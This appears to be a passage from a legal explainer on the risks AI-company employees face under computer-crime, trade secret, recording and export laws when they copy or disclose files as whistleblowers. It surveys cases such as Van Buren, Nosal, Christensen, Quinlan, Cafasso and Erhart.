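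The Third Circuit's 2025 decision in *NRA Group, LLC v. Nicole Durenleau* protects employees more firmly. Durenleau, a manager at a debt-collection firm, was at home with COVID when she needed a password to deal with an expired licence. She gave her login to a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, who opened Durenleau's spreadsheet of passwords and later emailed it to her. Both women broke company policy. They had also complained of sexual harassment, and soon after they left, the firm sued them under the CFAA, the DTSA and state law.

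The court held that, without evidence of code-based hacking, current employees do not violate the CFAA by breaking a workplace computer-use policy. It pointed employers to contract and tort claims instead. It also held that the passwords were not trade secrets, because their value lay in what they protected. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to Law360's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026). The ruling therefore binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands.

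### When federal prosecutors will bring a CFAA case

The Justice Department last updated its charging policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, in May 2022. Under the policy, federal prosecutors may charge an employee with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, the employee entered an area that was unconditionally off limits, and the employee knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Prosecutors cannot base such a charge on a rule that staff may open a folder "for business purposes only".

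The commentary to the policy keeps an exception for contracts and policies that forbid a person from ever opening particular files. This exception is hard to reconcile with the requirement that code or configuration create the division. It is safer for an employee to assume that a total written ban may be enough to create it.

According to the commentary, a technological barrier can count even if it fails to keep anyone out, and its presence can help to prove that the employee knew the area was closed. Prosecutors should decline cases of good-faith security research, which the policy defines as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. A search for proof of an executive's misconduct would not qualify. The policy gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors or a company that brings a civil suit.

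### Four ways of reaching a file

Under *Van Buren*, an engineer whose role includes reading run logs can open one without violating the CFAA, even if the only reason is to check a suspicion about a colleague. The engineer may still break other laws by copying the log.

A folder left open by mistake is a harder case. An engineer who finds an executive's folder readable on a shared drive has not bypassed a password, so under Kerr's test the access was authorized, and the Third Circuit would probably agree. This is less certain if a notice bars everyone outside a small group, or if the engineer knows that the company meant to lock the folder. Each further visit makes a claim of accident less believable. Someone who comes across the folder once, stops, notes how they came to see it and calls a lawyer is in a much better position than someone who keeps going back.

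*Durenleau* does not necessarily make it safe to use a colleague's login, because the facts there were unusually innocent. The colleague had agreed, and the file belonged to the woman who wanted it. An engineer who borrows a login because their own account cannot open the weights directory is entering an area that the company has closed to them. The charging policy lists using another person's account on a shared system as an example of conduct that prosecutors may charge. If the colleague has not agreed, the engineer has hardly any defence.

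Logging in after the job has ended is the most dangerous of the four. David Nosal, the defendant in the 2012 case, had left the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry to set up a competitor. The firm revoked his access, and he later conspired with other former employees to use the password of his former secretary, who still worked there. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction in 2016. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) quotes the court's reasoning that an unequivocal revocation "closes both the front door and the back door". According to Proskauer's *United States v. Nosal* (2016), he received a year and a day in prison and a $60,000 fine, and had to pay about $828,000 in restitution.

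An account that still works after an employee's last day does not prove that the company permits its use. The charging policy treats an express revocation as the end of authorization, but it does not allow prosecutors to argue that a contract term ended it automatically. A resignation with no further message from the company falls between these two cases. It is safer for a former employee who needs a document to have a lawyer ask the company to preserve it, because even one login to fetch old notes could make the employee a defendant. During a notice period, an employee normally keeps their existing access unless the company says otherwise.

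### California's wider computer-crime law

An employee in California can comply with the CFAA and still commit a computer crime under state law. *California Penal Code Section 502* (2024) covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and takes, copies or uses its data "without permission". Copying a file without permission can therefore violate the statute even if the company allowed the employee to open it.

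Prosecutors can charge this as a felony, with up to three years in custody and a $10,000 fine, or as a misdemeanor, with up to a year in jail. The company can also sue for its losses, including the reasonable cost of checking whether anyone altered or deleted its data, and the court may award the company its legal fees. Unlike the CFAA, § 502 sets no minimum loss for a civil suit. The employee may have to forfeit a computer they own and used to store the data.

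In *United States v. Christensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied both laws to the same people. Anthony Pellicano, a private investigator, had paid a Los Angeles police officer, Mark Arneson, to search confidential databases. A telephone company employee had looked up line information that helped Pellicano tap phones. The court vacated the CFAA convictions because the instructions had allowed the jury to convict for misuse of information without any unauthorized access. It refused the defendants' request to read § 502 the same way, because the California law "merely requires knowing access". Under § 502, the access is unlawful if the person takes, copies or uses the data without permission.

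The court then upheld the defendants' federal identity theft convictions because an intent to violate § 502 was enough to support them. An employee who uses someone else's login could therefore face a federal charge based on California law, even where the CFAA does not apply.

Section 502 exempts acts within the scope of lawful employment, which means acts "reasonably necessary" to a work assignment. The exemption covers a safety tester who copies transcripts into the company's incident report. A tester who copies them to a memory stick for the Attorney General would have to show that the assignment required it, and few assignments do. In *Christensen*, the Ninth Circuit said it would have rejected this exemption for Arneson and the telephone worker.

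The tester has other arguments, but none is secure. A company policy that leaves staff free to report to the authorities might count as permission to copy what they need for a report. The tester could also argue that sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 of the Labor Code give that permission, but neither mentions copying. Section 502 does not make protected "labor relations activities" illegal, but that phrase more naturally covers organizing a union than reporting a training run.

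| Act | CFAA | § 502 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a log that one's role allows | No violation | Unlikely to be an offence |
| Copying that log to a personal device | No violation | Possible offence, unless the company permits it or the work requires it |
| Reading a folder left open by mistake | Unclear if a policy bars all access | Possible offence if the employee knows they lack permission |
| Using a colleague's login to reach a closed area | Probable violation, though *Durenleau* may help where it applies | Probable offence |
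| Logging in after the company has revoked access | Violation | Probable offence |

California courts have not all agreed with *Christensen*, according to Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California*. In *Chrisman v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), a state appeals court held that a police officer had not violated § 502 by looking up celebrities in a police database. State courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of California law.

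A more recent state ruling also helps employees. In 2021 Diana Teran, an adviser at the Los Angeles District Attorney's office, sent a colleague some court decisions about the discipline of sheriff's deputies. Several matched copies she had received in an earlier job at the Sheriff's Department. The state charged her with eleven felonies under § 502 and later reduced the number. The California Court of Appeal's *Teran v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2025) records that prosecutors argued § 502 would cover information an employee merely remembered from a former employer's computer. At oral argument they said Teran would violate it again by giving the documents to her own lawyers, although she might have a defence such as necessity.

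The court ordered an end to the prosecution. It refused to treat § 502 as a nondisclosure agreement with criminal penalties, despite the prosecutors' assurance that they would probably bring few such cases. But the ruling applies only to purely public court records. The court reasoned that requiring permission makes sense where the owner has some right to control how people use the data. An AI company clearly has such a right over an unpublished log. Employees can still cite the court's view that the Legislature was mainly concerned with hacking and tampering, and that employers already have civil remedies for leaks.

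California's Attorney General argued for the broad reading in *Teran*, on behalf of the prosecution. SB 53 directs covered employees to the same office, and it would be strange for that office to prosecute someone over files sent to its own hotline. But county district attorneys can also bring charges under § 502, and the Los Angeles District Attorney filed a brief supporting the prosecution in *Teran*.

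### The two intents in federal trade secret theft

Section 1832 of Title 18 makes it a federal crime to steal a trade secret, to copy, download or send one without authorization, or to receive one knowing it was stolen. Making a copy that never leaves the employee's laptop can violate the statute, and so can an attempt. An honest whistleblower's main protection is that the prosecutor must also prove two kinds of intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

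The employee must have intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. A person who copies a log only to give it to the FBI lacks this intent, because they don't mean for anyone to make money from the secret. An engineer who passes the log to an investor betting against the company's shares probably has it. An engineer who copies training code to use in their next job probably has it too, even if the same folder also contains evidence for a lawyer.

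The prosecutor must also prove that the employee intended to injure the owner or knew that the offence would do so. This is a weaker protection, since anyone who reports a company expects it to suffer. The defence can argue that the injury has to come from losing the secret, not from a fine for breaking the law, and the secret keeps its value if officials keep the log confidential. This reading of § 1832 is sensible, but the statute does not define "injure", and a judge might accept any harm that the employee foresaw.

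The hope of a reward makes the economic benefit element less certain. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. A prosecutor could argue that an employee who sends in secret files to earn an award is using the secrets for economic benefit. The better view is that the award pays for exposing the violation. Its size depends on the penalty, not on what a competitor would pay for the files, and an informant whose evidence contains no trade secrets can earn just as much.

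The immunity supports this view for the disclosure itself, and it probably applies even if the employee hopes to be paid. An employee accused of copying would mainly argue that they lacked the intent that the offense requires.

State laws may define the crime differently. California's trade secret theft statute, section 499c of the Penal Code, applies to a person who intends to deprive the owner of control of the secret or to appropriate it to their own or another's use, and it does not require an economic benefit. Read literally, "another's use" could include a regulator's use in an investigation. The federal immunity should protect a confidential disclosure from that charge, but its protection for copying is again less certain.

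### Linwei Ding and Sergey Aleynikov

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. He stole thousands of pages containing secrets about Google's AI technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to copy and improve on Google's computing platform (Business Today, 2026).

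Ding's lawyer argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that prosecutors and Google were turning the company's employee rules into criminal law. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that she told the jury, "You can be a bad employee", and added that this was not a crime. She was right that being a bad employee is not a crime, but the jury had evidence of a business that could profit from the files. A prosecutor would not have that evidence against an engineer who gave one log to an investigator.

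Judge Vince Chhabria later set aside the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft convictions stood. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that each theft count carried up to 10 years in prison. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year. He must also pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

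Sergey Aleynikov's case shows that defeating a federal charge may not end the matter. Aleynikov wrote high-speed trading software at the bank Goldman Sachs. In 2009, shortly before joining a start-up in the same business, he copied a large amount of the bank's source code to a server in Germany. A federal jury convicted him in 2010 under § 1832 and a law on stolen property, and the court sentenced him to more than eight years in prison.

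He had served about a year when the federal appeals court in New York reversed both convictions in 2012. At that time § 1832 covered only secrets related to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce, and Goldman Sachs did not intend to sell its trading system. The court also held that the code was not "goods" under the stolen property law. Congress responded within months by extending § 1832 to products and services "used in or intended for use in" such commerce. An AI company's internal training code would now normally qualify, because the company uses it to build models that it sells across the country.

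New York prosecutors then charged Aleynikov over the same copying. The Constitution allows this because state and federal governments each enforce their own criminal law. A jury convicted him in 2015 of unlawful use of secret scientific material. The trial judge threw out the verdict, but an appeals court restored it, and the state's highest court agreed in 2018. The state law required a "tangible reproduction" of the material, and the court held that code stored on a physical drive qualified.

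The New York offence requires an intent to appropriate the use of the material, but not an intent that anyone should profit, so whistleblowers have less protection under it than under § 1832. An employee who gives the only copy to an official has a good argument that they never meant to appropriate anything, but the argument is weaker if they keep another copy at home indefinitely.

### The indictment of Ivonne Saavedra

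New Jersey prosecuted Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk for the North Bergen school board, for taking documents to support her own lawsuit. She sued the board in 2009 for discrimination and retaliation, and during discovery her lawyer produced several hundred of the board's documents. Some were originals, and some contained confidential information about students. The board's lawyer told the county prosecutor, and in 2012 a grand jury indicted Saavedra for theft and official misconduct.

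Saavedra asked the courts to dismiss the indictment. She relied on *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright*, in which New Jersey's highest court had protected some employees who copy documents for a discrimination case. In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), the same court refused by 6–1. It explained that *Quinlan* had decided when an employer may punish an employee for taking documents, and had not protected the employee from prosecution. Saavedra could have asked for the documents through discovery. She could still argue that she honestly believed she had a right to take them, which is a defence to theft in New Jersey, but only at trial. The dissenting judge warned that the threat of prosecution would frighten employees out of bringing discrimination claims.

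An ordinary AI company employee could be charged with theft, but not with official misconduct, which applies only to public servants. The DTSA did not exist when Saavedra took the documents, and its immunity would probably not have helped, because theft of documents is not a trade secret offence and trade secret law does not protect information like student records.

An AI employee could face a similar charge over paper files or a company laptop. Taking an original is especially risky because it deprives the company of the document and may look like an attempt to hide evidence. A lawyer who receives documents from a client may later have to produce them to the other side, as Saavedra's did, so the company can learn what the employee took.

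### Secret recordings

If an executive orders a misuse, an employee who hears it may want to record the next meeting. In California, this is usually a crime without the consent of everyone in the meeting. Section 632 of the Penal Code covers confidential communications, whether in person or by phone or video. A conversation is confidential if someone in it reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500 and up to a year in jail, or a longer term in state prison. The people recorded can also sue for $5,000 per violation.

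Section 633.5 makes an exception for a participant who records a conversation to get evidence of certain crimes by another participant, including extortion, kidnapping, bribery and violent felonies. Theft of model weights, lies to a regulator and secret training runs are not among the listed crimes, so most AI employees could not rely on this exception.

Federal law and most states, including New York, allow a conversation to be recorded if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. Recording a call from New York can still be risky if a colleague is in California. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the state's all-party consent rule in a civil case over calls that a brokerage's Atlanta office had recorded with clients in California. Secretly recording a meeting without being part of it or having any participant's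 consent can also violate federal wiretap law.

An illegal recording may also be of little use as evidence. Section 632 bars it from civil and administrative proceedings, except to prove the illegal recording itself, though California's Supreme Court has allowed such recordings in criminal trials. Detailed notes written straight after the meeting carry none of this risk under § 632, though they may be less persuasive. They may still contain trade secrets, and the employee should treat them accordingly.

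### Export controls and classified work

Export law can apply to a file even if the employee never leaves the United States. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign national inside the country, unless that person is a permanent resident or has certain protected status. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The State Department has separate rules for technical data about weapons and other military items.

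The export rules for model weights are uncertain. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Other export controls still apply to some AI files, including controls on advanced chip design and on certain military uses and destinations. The department can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a particular company, so an employee may not find every restriction in the published rules. The department keeps changing its AI controls, so a lawyer should check the rules in force at the time. Weights that a company has already published for anyone to download generally fall outside the regulations.

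A confidential report to an American official in the United States involves no export, but the way other people handle the files could. For example, a lawyer may have a foreign colleague who would read the technical files, or may store them on a server abroad. The employee should raise this with the lawyer before handing anything over. Sending a controlled file to a regulator in London or Brussels is an export, whatever the reason, and may need a licence.

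Classified information has far stricter rules. AI companies now work for defence and intelligence agencies, and some of their staff hold security clearances. A contractor's employee who knowingly removes classified documents without authority, intending to keep them somewhere unauthorized, faces up to five years in prison under 18 U.S.C. § 1924. The Espionage Act sets a maximum of 10 years for giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it. Neither law makes an exception for people who want to expose wrongdoing.

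The DTSA's list of safe recipients can be misleading here, because most attorneys and officials have no clearance and no right to see classified files. Giving a lawyer a classified run log could therefore be safe under trade secret law and still be a serious crime under the Espionage Act. An employee can normally go to the inspector general of the agency the company works for, and people who work for intelligence agencies have a statutory route to the congressional intelligence committees. The employee should first describe the concern in unclassified terms and ask the inspector general's office how to submit the rest, leaving the documents on the system where they belong.

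## How much an employee may copy

An employee who was allowed to open a file can still lose in court for copying it. Judges call it "self-help" when an employee gathers an employer's documents without permission or legal process. They ask whether the copying was reasonable rather than applying a page limit, and their tests differ by court and by type of claim.

When a company fires an employee for copying and the employee sues for retaliation, the court asks whether the copying was "protected activity", conduct the company may not punish. If the company instead sues the employee for breaching a confidentiality agreement, the court asks whether public policy excuses the breach. The federal immunity doesn't settle either question. *Loftus* ended before any court had decided how many documents Timothy Loftus could take.

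### Tests from discrimination cases

The Supreme Court of New Jersey set out the most detailed test in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp.* (2010). Joyce Quinlan, the company's executive director of human resources, believed it had passed her over for promotion because she was a woman. According to Littler (2010), a law firm that advises employers, she secretly copied more than 1,800 pages that her job allowed her to see and gave them to her lawyer. Many of the pages contained employees' Social Security numbers and salaries. She had signed a confidentiality agreement.

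Quinlan sued in 2003, and the company fired her after learning that she had also copied her boss's performance appraisal. According to Cole Schotz, another law firm, a jury awarded her over $10 million, including legal fees. An appeals court reversed the verdict, but New Jersey's highest court reinstated it by a 5–2 vote.

The ruling protects less than the size of the award suggests. Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim* explains that the court protected the use of the appraisal by Quinlan's lawyers when they questioned a witness before trial, but not her copying. Curtiss-Wright could therefore have fired her for taking the document, but not for her lawyers' use of it, and the jury found that she was fired for their use.

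The court listed seven factors for future cases. Wilentz's *What Can Employers Do About Document Theft?* (2018) explains that the first favours an employee who came across a document in the normal course of work and counts against one who snooped around the office. Another factor is why the employee copied a document instead of describing it and requesting it through discovery.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, had adopted a six-factor test two years earlier in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance*. Kathy Niswander, a claims manager, had joined a class action over women's pay. Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit Applies Balancing Test in Retaliation Case* (2008) explains that the lawyers asked each plaintiff for any documents that might support the case. Niswander sent confidential claims documents that she already had for her work.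 The documents had nothing to do with pay, but she thought they would remind her of times when the company had retaliated against her. The insurer found out and fired her.

The Sixth Circuit ruled for the insurer because the documents were only weakly connected to Niswander's claim, even though she had obtained them innocently and given them only to her lawyers. An employee who needs only a reminder can write notes instead of copying documents.

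In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas* (1996), the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim from an employee who had searched his supervisor's office. O'Day did this on the evening after the company denied him a promotion, looking for his own personnel file, which he was not supposed to see. He found a handwritten list ranking employees for layoff, photocopied it with several other documents, and later showed them to a colleague on the list. The court called this a serious breach of trust and held that age discrimination law did not protect it.

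Copying can also reduce what an employee recovers for an unlawful dismissal. Sometimes a company discovers the copying only after it has fired the employee for an illegal reason. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), if the company proves it would have fired the employee for the copying alone, the employee normally can't get the job back, and back pay stops on the date of the discovery.

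### The Ninth Circuit on bulk copying

Neither *Quinlan* nor *Niswander* lists the amount copied as a separate factor, but the amount was decisive in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). Mary Cafasso copied nearly eleven gigabytes, or tens of thousands of pages, and then filed a *qui tam* suit accusing the company of defrauding the government. The company sued her for breaching a confidentiality agreement. She had chosen the files by name, without opening any of them.

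Cafasso argued that public policy should excuse a whistleblower's breach of a confidentiality agreement. The Ninth Circuit saw "some merit" in such an exception but did not decide whether it exists, because it would not cover her "vast and indiscriminate" copying. The court reasoned that if the exception covered such copying, employees could ignore any confidentiality agreement as long as they later filed a *qui tam* suit. An employee relying on the exception would have to show that removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue the claim.

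| Issue | *Quinlan* (seven factors) | *Niswander* (six factors) | *Cafasso* (guidance only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 1. How the employee got the document | 1. How the employee got the documents | Not discussed as a factor |
| Recipient | 2. What the employee did with it | 2. Who received them | Not discussed as a factor |
| Content | 3. What kind of document it is, such as privileged, trade secret or personal | 3. How confidential the contents are, and how relevant to the claim | Whether the claim needs these particular documents |
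| Company policy | 4. Whether a clear policy forbade disclosure, and whether the company enforced it | 5. The scope of the company's privacy policy | The employee had signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Disruption | 5. The document's relevance, weighed against disruption to the business | None | None |
| Reason and alternatives | 6. Why the employee copied it instead of describing it or waiting for discovery | 4. Why the employee handed them over, for example to answer a discovery request; 6. Whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking the policy | Whether removal was reasonably necessary |
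| Amount | No separate factor | No separate factor | Decisive when "vast and indiscriminate" |
| Wider effect | 7. The effect on discrimination law and on the balance of employers' and employees' rights | None | Whether the exception would make confidentiality agreements worthless |

*Quinlan* and *Niswander* apply imperfectly to whistleblowers because both assume a lawsuit in which the employee can demand documents through discovery. An engineer who reports to a regulator and never sues has no such right, but can describe a document and hope the agency asks for it.

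### What Charles Erhart copied

*Erhart v. BofI* shows how a court applies the "reasonably necessary" standard to an employee who reported to regulators. Charles Matthew Erhart became an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in September 2013 and signed a confidentiality agreement. In January 2015 he contacted the SEC because he thought the bank had withheld information the agency had subpoenaed. In February he sent the SEC confidential details about a loan customer he suspected of operating as an unregistered investment adviser.

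The California Court of Appeal's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2023) records that Erhart took home about 500 printed pages in February and March. He also emailed files to his personal account and downloaded others to his own computer, including audit reports, messages from regulators, wire transfer details and parts of loan files.

On March 5 Erhart's supervisor resigned abruptly after a loud meeting with the chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants. Erhart called in sick the next day, went on medical leave and never returned. He phoned the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and one of its attorneys asked him to bring any files he had to a meeting.

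That same day, Erhart emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' Social Security numbers. He later said he wanted her to keep it safe because he feared the bank would destroy evidence. She opened it briefly and didn't share it with anyone. Erhart also viewed some of the bank's documents on his girlfriend's computer because it had software that his own lacked. His girlfriend never looked at them.

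Erhart sued the bank for retaliation in October 2015. *The New York Times* reported the suit the next day, and the share price of the bank's parent company fell 30 percent. Within days the bank countersued for breach of contract, conversion, fraud and computer offences, among other claims. It did not bring a trade secret claim, and Congress had not yet passed the federal immunity. The bank also accused Erhart of deleting hundreds of files from his work laptop, but in *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc.* (2016) the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California refused to sanction him for destroying evidence.

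### The 2017 ruling on each disclosure

In *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc.* (2017), the bank asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California to reject Erhart's whistleblower defences without a trial. Judge Cynthia Bashant mostly refused. She found a strong interest in enforcing the confidentiality agreement, partly because it protected customers' privacy, and an equally strong policy of protecting whistleblowers. Which of the two prevailed depended on what Erhart had done with the information.

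Erhart's reports to the SEC and the banking regulator were the easiest to decide. If his account was true, the agreement could not stop him from giving regulators information about suspected wrongdoing. Enforcing it against his messages to the SEC would also have violated the agency's Rule 21F-17.

Judge Bashant accepted the exception for copying that the Ninth Circuit had left open in *Cafasso*. Whistleblowers often need documents to support their allegations, and copying reduces the risk that a company will destroy the proof before anyone investigates. But a jury would have to decide whether Erhart's copying was reasonably necessary. Erhart swore he had opened every document in the course of his work and that each related to a specific allegation. The judge had seen lists of the files and noted that many appeared relevant.

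A jury also had to decide whether Erhart emailed his mother to protect relevant information from what he reasonably saw as a risk of destruction. If so, the agreement was unenforceable on this point; otherwise, the bank could recover for the breach. Judge Bashant contrasted Erhart with O'Day, who had shown a layoff list to someone with a personal interest in it. Erhart's mother had nothing to gain from bank records. The judge reached a similar conclusion about the girlfriend's computer.

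None of Erhart's defences would have covered a leak to the press. Judge Bashant relied on *Tides v. Boeing*, a 2011 Ninth Circuit ruling that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not protect leaks to the media. The bank had proved that Erhart and his lawyer communicated with a reporter, but not that they disclosed anything confidential, which both denied. Some later accounts omit this. Littler, for example, states as fact that Erhart sent documents to the newspaper.

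Erhart had also put confidential information in his public complaint. The test was again whether the disclosure was reasonably necessary, this time to pursue his retaliation claim. The bank argued that he wanted to hurt it and help investors who had bet against its shares, which left another dispute for trial. Since 2016, an employee in this position has been able to avoid much of the risk by filing any document that contains a trade secret under seal.

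The judge applied the same reasoning to the bank's tort claims, such as conversion. If the law lets an employee give documents to the government, the judge reasoned, the employer can't demand damages for the same act. The judge did not decide whether this also applies to claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because neither side had argued the point.

### The trial, the appeals and the chief executive's suit

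In May 2022, after a three-week trial, a jury awarded Erhart $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 for defamation by Garrabrants, who had called him incompetent. Erhart also defeated all six of the bank's counterclaims, according to a press release, *Whistleblower Wins Jury Verdict Against BofI Federal Bank* (2022). Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict* (2023) reports that the trial court later awarded him $2.4 million in legal fees.

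The bank appealed and lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025). Law360's *BofI Federal Bank, Petitioner v. Charles Matthew Erhart* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October. The appeal was about damages, defamation and the reason for the dismissal, so the Ninth Circuit did not review whether the copying was reasonable. Its decision is also unpublished, so it sets no precedent.

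The bank had separately sued Erhart's mother and his former girlfriend. The Ninth Circuit held that the jury could treat those suits as evidence of the bank's hostility toward him, but the two women had still been made defendants. An employee who asks a relative to keep a file safe may expose that person to a lawsuit, and a lawyer can keep the file with much better legal protection.

Garrabrants sued Erhart too, in state court, because the files included Garrabrants's tax records and account statements. The jury found that Erhart was whistleblowing in good faith and that Garrabrants's information was material to the whistleblowing. It still held Erhart liable for invasion of privacy, receiving stolen property and violating section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's computer-crime law. Garrabrants won $1,502 in damages. The judge then ordered Erhart to pay about $1.3 million for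 Garrabrants's legal fees.

The California Court of Appeal reversed the whole judgment in December 2023 because the trial judge had misinstructed the jury, and sent the case back. Two of its corrections help employees who copy files. First, theft requires an intent to steal, so an employee who honestly believes they have a right to take a document may have a defence. Second, a whistleblower who raises justification against a privacy claim does not have to prove they believed the documents would otherwise have disappeared.

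The court also held that only the owner or lessee of data can sue under section 502. This helps an employee sued by an executive whose personal information appears in a file, but not one sued by an AI company over its own logs.

### Who has to prove that copying was necessary

In a contract case, the company must first prove the agreement, the breach and the resulting damage. The employee must then prove that public policy excuses the breach. Under the 2017 *Erhart* ruling, the employee must show that removing the documents was reasonably necessary to support their allegations. Quoting *Cafasso* in the complaint is not enough for the company to win, but an employee who cannot explain why they took a file will probably lose on that file.

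Erhart did not have to meet this burden in 2017, because the bank was trying to win before trial and so had to show that the facts left nothing for a jury to decide. It had not shown that his copying was indiscriminate. In an extreme case like Cafasso's, a judge can rule against the employee without a trial.

In a retaliation case under Sarbanes-Oxley or section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the employee must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. BofI said that Erhart had abandoned his job, and it produced written policies on absence. It lost this point because it offered no evidence that it had ever fired anyone else for failing to return from medical leave.

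The same reasoning should apply to a company that cites a ban on copying. Suppose an AI company has known for years that engineers send run logs to their personal accounts and has never disciplined anyone for it. If it fires the one engineer who sent a log to the Attorney General, it will struggle to prove that the copying was the real reason.

### *Vannoy* and copying for a government reward

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Vannoy v. Celanese Corporation* (2011) deals with an employee who took much more personal data than an investigator was likely to need. Matthew Vannoy ran the corporate credit card program at Celanese, a chemical company. In 2007 he complained internally that staff were charging expenses without proper records. He also applied to an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) program that pays for tips about unpaid tax, and sent it 33 documents containing confidential company information.

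Celanese later searched Vannoy's sent email and found that he had sent a file with the Social Security numbers of 1,600 current and former employees to an account in his partner's name. The company fired him in January 2008. An administrative judge dismissed his Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, reasoning that the act does not protect people who obtain documents illegally. The judge also noted that Vannoy had taken some data that he never sent to the IRS.

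The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board reversed that decision. It reasoned that Congress had created reward programs to get inside information from people like Vannoy, and that this policy was in tension with a company's legitimate confidentiality rules. The Board did not hold that his copying was protected, but ordered a hearing on whether the documents were the kind of information those programs seek and whether the way he moved them was protected.

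Sarbanes-Oxley covers only "lawful" acts by employees. The board noted that the police had investigated Vannoy without bringing charges. Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, objects that the board never explained what "lawful" means. The criticism is fair, because a decision by local police not to charge someone is a poor test of whether the person broke the law.

Vannoy won before a different judge in July 2013, according to Orrick's *SOX Gone Wild*. The company's conduct seems to have helped him a lot. The Employment Law Group, a firm that represents whistleblowers, reports that the judge accused Celanese officials of fabricating evidence and linked the firing to Vannoy's refusal to approve expenses for senior executives, including the chief executive. An employee with the same spreadsheet but a more careful employer might well lose.

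The Fourth Circuit upheld a stronger claim in *Deltek v. Department of Labor* (2016). An employee had sent company documents to a home email account that her husband also used. An administrative judge found that she had sent only relevant documents, reasonably feared colleagues would shred them, and wanted them to support her allegations. The company's top lawyer had also told her to gather information for her internal complaint. The court agreed that this copying would not have justified firing her.

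### Which facts predict the outcome

| Case | What the employee took | Sensitive contents | Who received it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *O'Day* (1996) | A layoff list and several other documents | Personnel decisions | A colleague | Not protected |
| *Niswander* (2008) | Insurance claims documents | Policyholders' information | Her lawyers | Employee lost |
| *Quinlan* (2010) | More than 1,800 pages | Social security numbers, salaries | Her lawyer | Copying not protected, but employee won over the use of one document |
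| *Cafasso* (2011) | Nearly 11 gigabytes | Confidential company files | Copied for her own use before she sued | Company won on the contract |
| *Vannoy* (2011, 2013) | 33 documents sent to the IRS, and other files | 1,600 social security numbers | The IRS; his partner's email account | Employee won after a hearing |
| *Deltek* (2016) | Selected documents | Confidential company files | A home account shared with her husband | Employee won |
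| *Erhart* (2017, 2022) | About 500 printed pages, and electronic files | Customers' social security numbers, the chief executive's tax records | Regulators, his lawyer, his mother | Defences went to trial; employee won |

These cases involve different laws, so they offer only a rough guide. The best predictor of the result is whether the documents were relevant to the employee's claims. Deltek's employee chose documents that supported her allegations, and Erhart swore that he had done the same. Niswander's documents were not relevant to her pay claim, and Cafasso could not have known which of hers were relevant because she had not opened them.

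Lawful access seems nearly essential, but it isn't enough. O'Day lost after searching a private office, and Niswander lost even though she already had her documents for work.

The amount matters mostly as evidence of how carefully the employee chose. Nothing in these cases suggests that 500 pages are safe and 2,000 are not. An employee who can explain why they took each document is in a good position, but that gets harder with more documents. The sensitivity of the documents predicts the outcome less well than one might expect, since three of the employees who won had taken social security numbers. Taking sensitive documents still increases the harm the company can point to, and it gives the people whose information was taken a reason to sue.

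A regulator or a lawyer is the safest recipient. Courts have tolerated sharing documents with a relative or partner who only stored them, but not with a colleague who could use them. A real fear that documents will be destroyed helps most with the copies that are hardest to justify, such as the spreadsheet Erhart sent to his mother. The fear is more convincing if it rests on something specific. Erhart, for example, said that bank staff were breaking into his locked cabinets and his computer at work.

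### The argument over self-help

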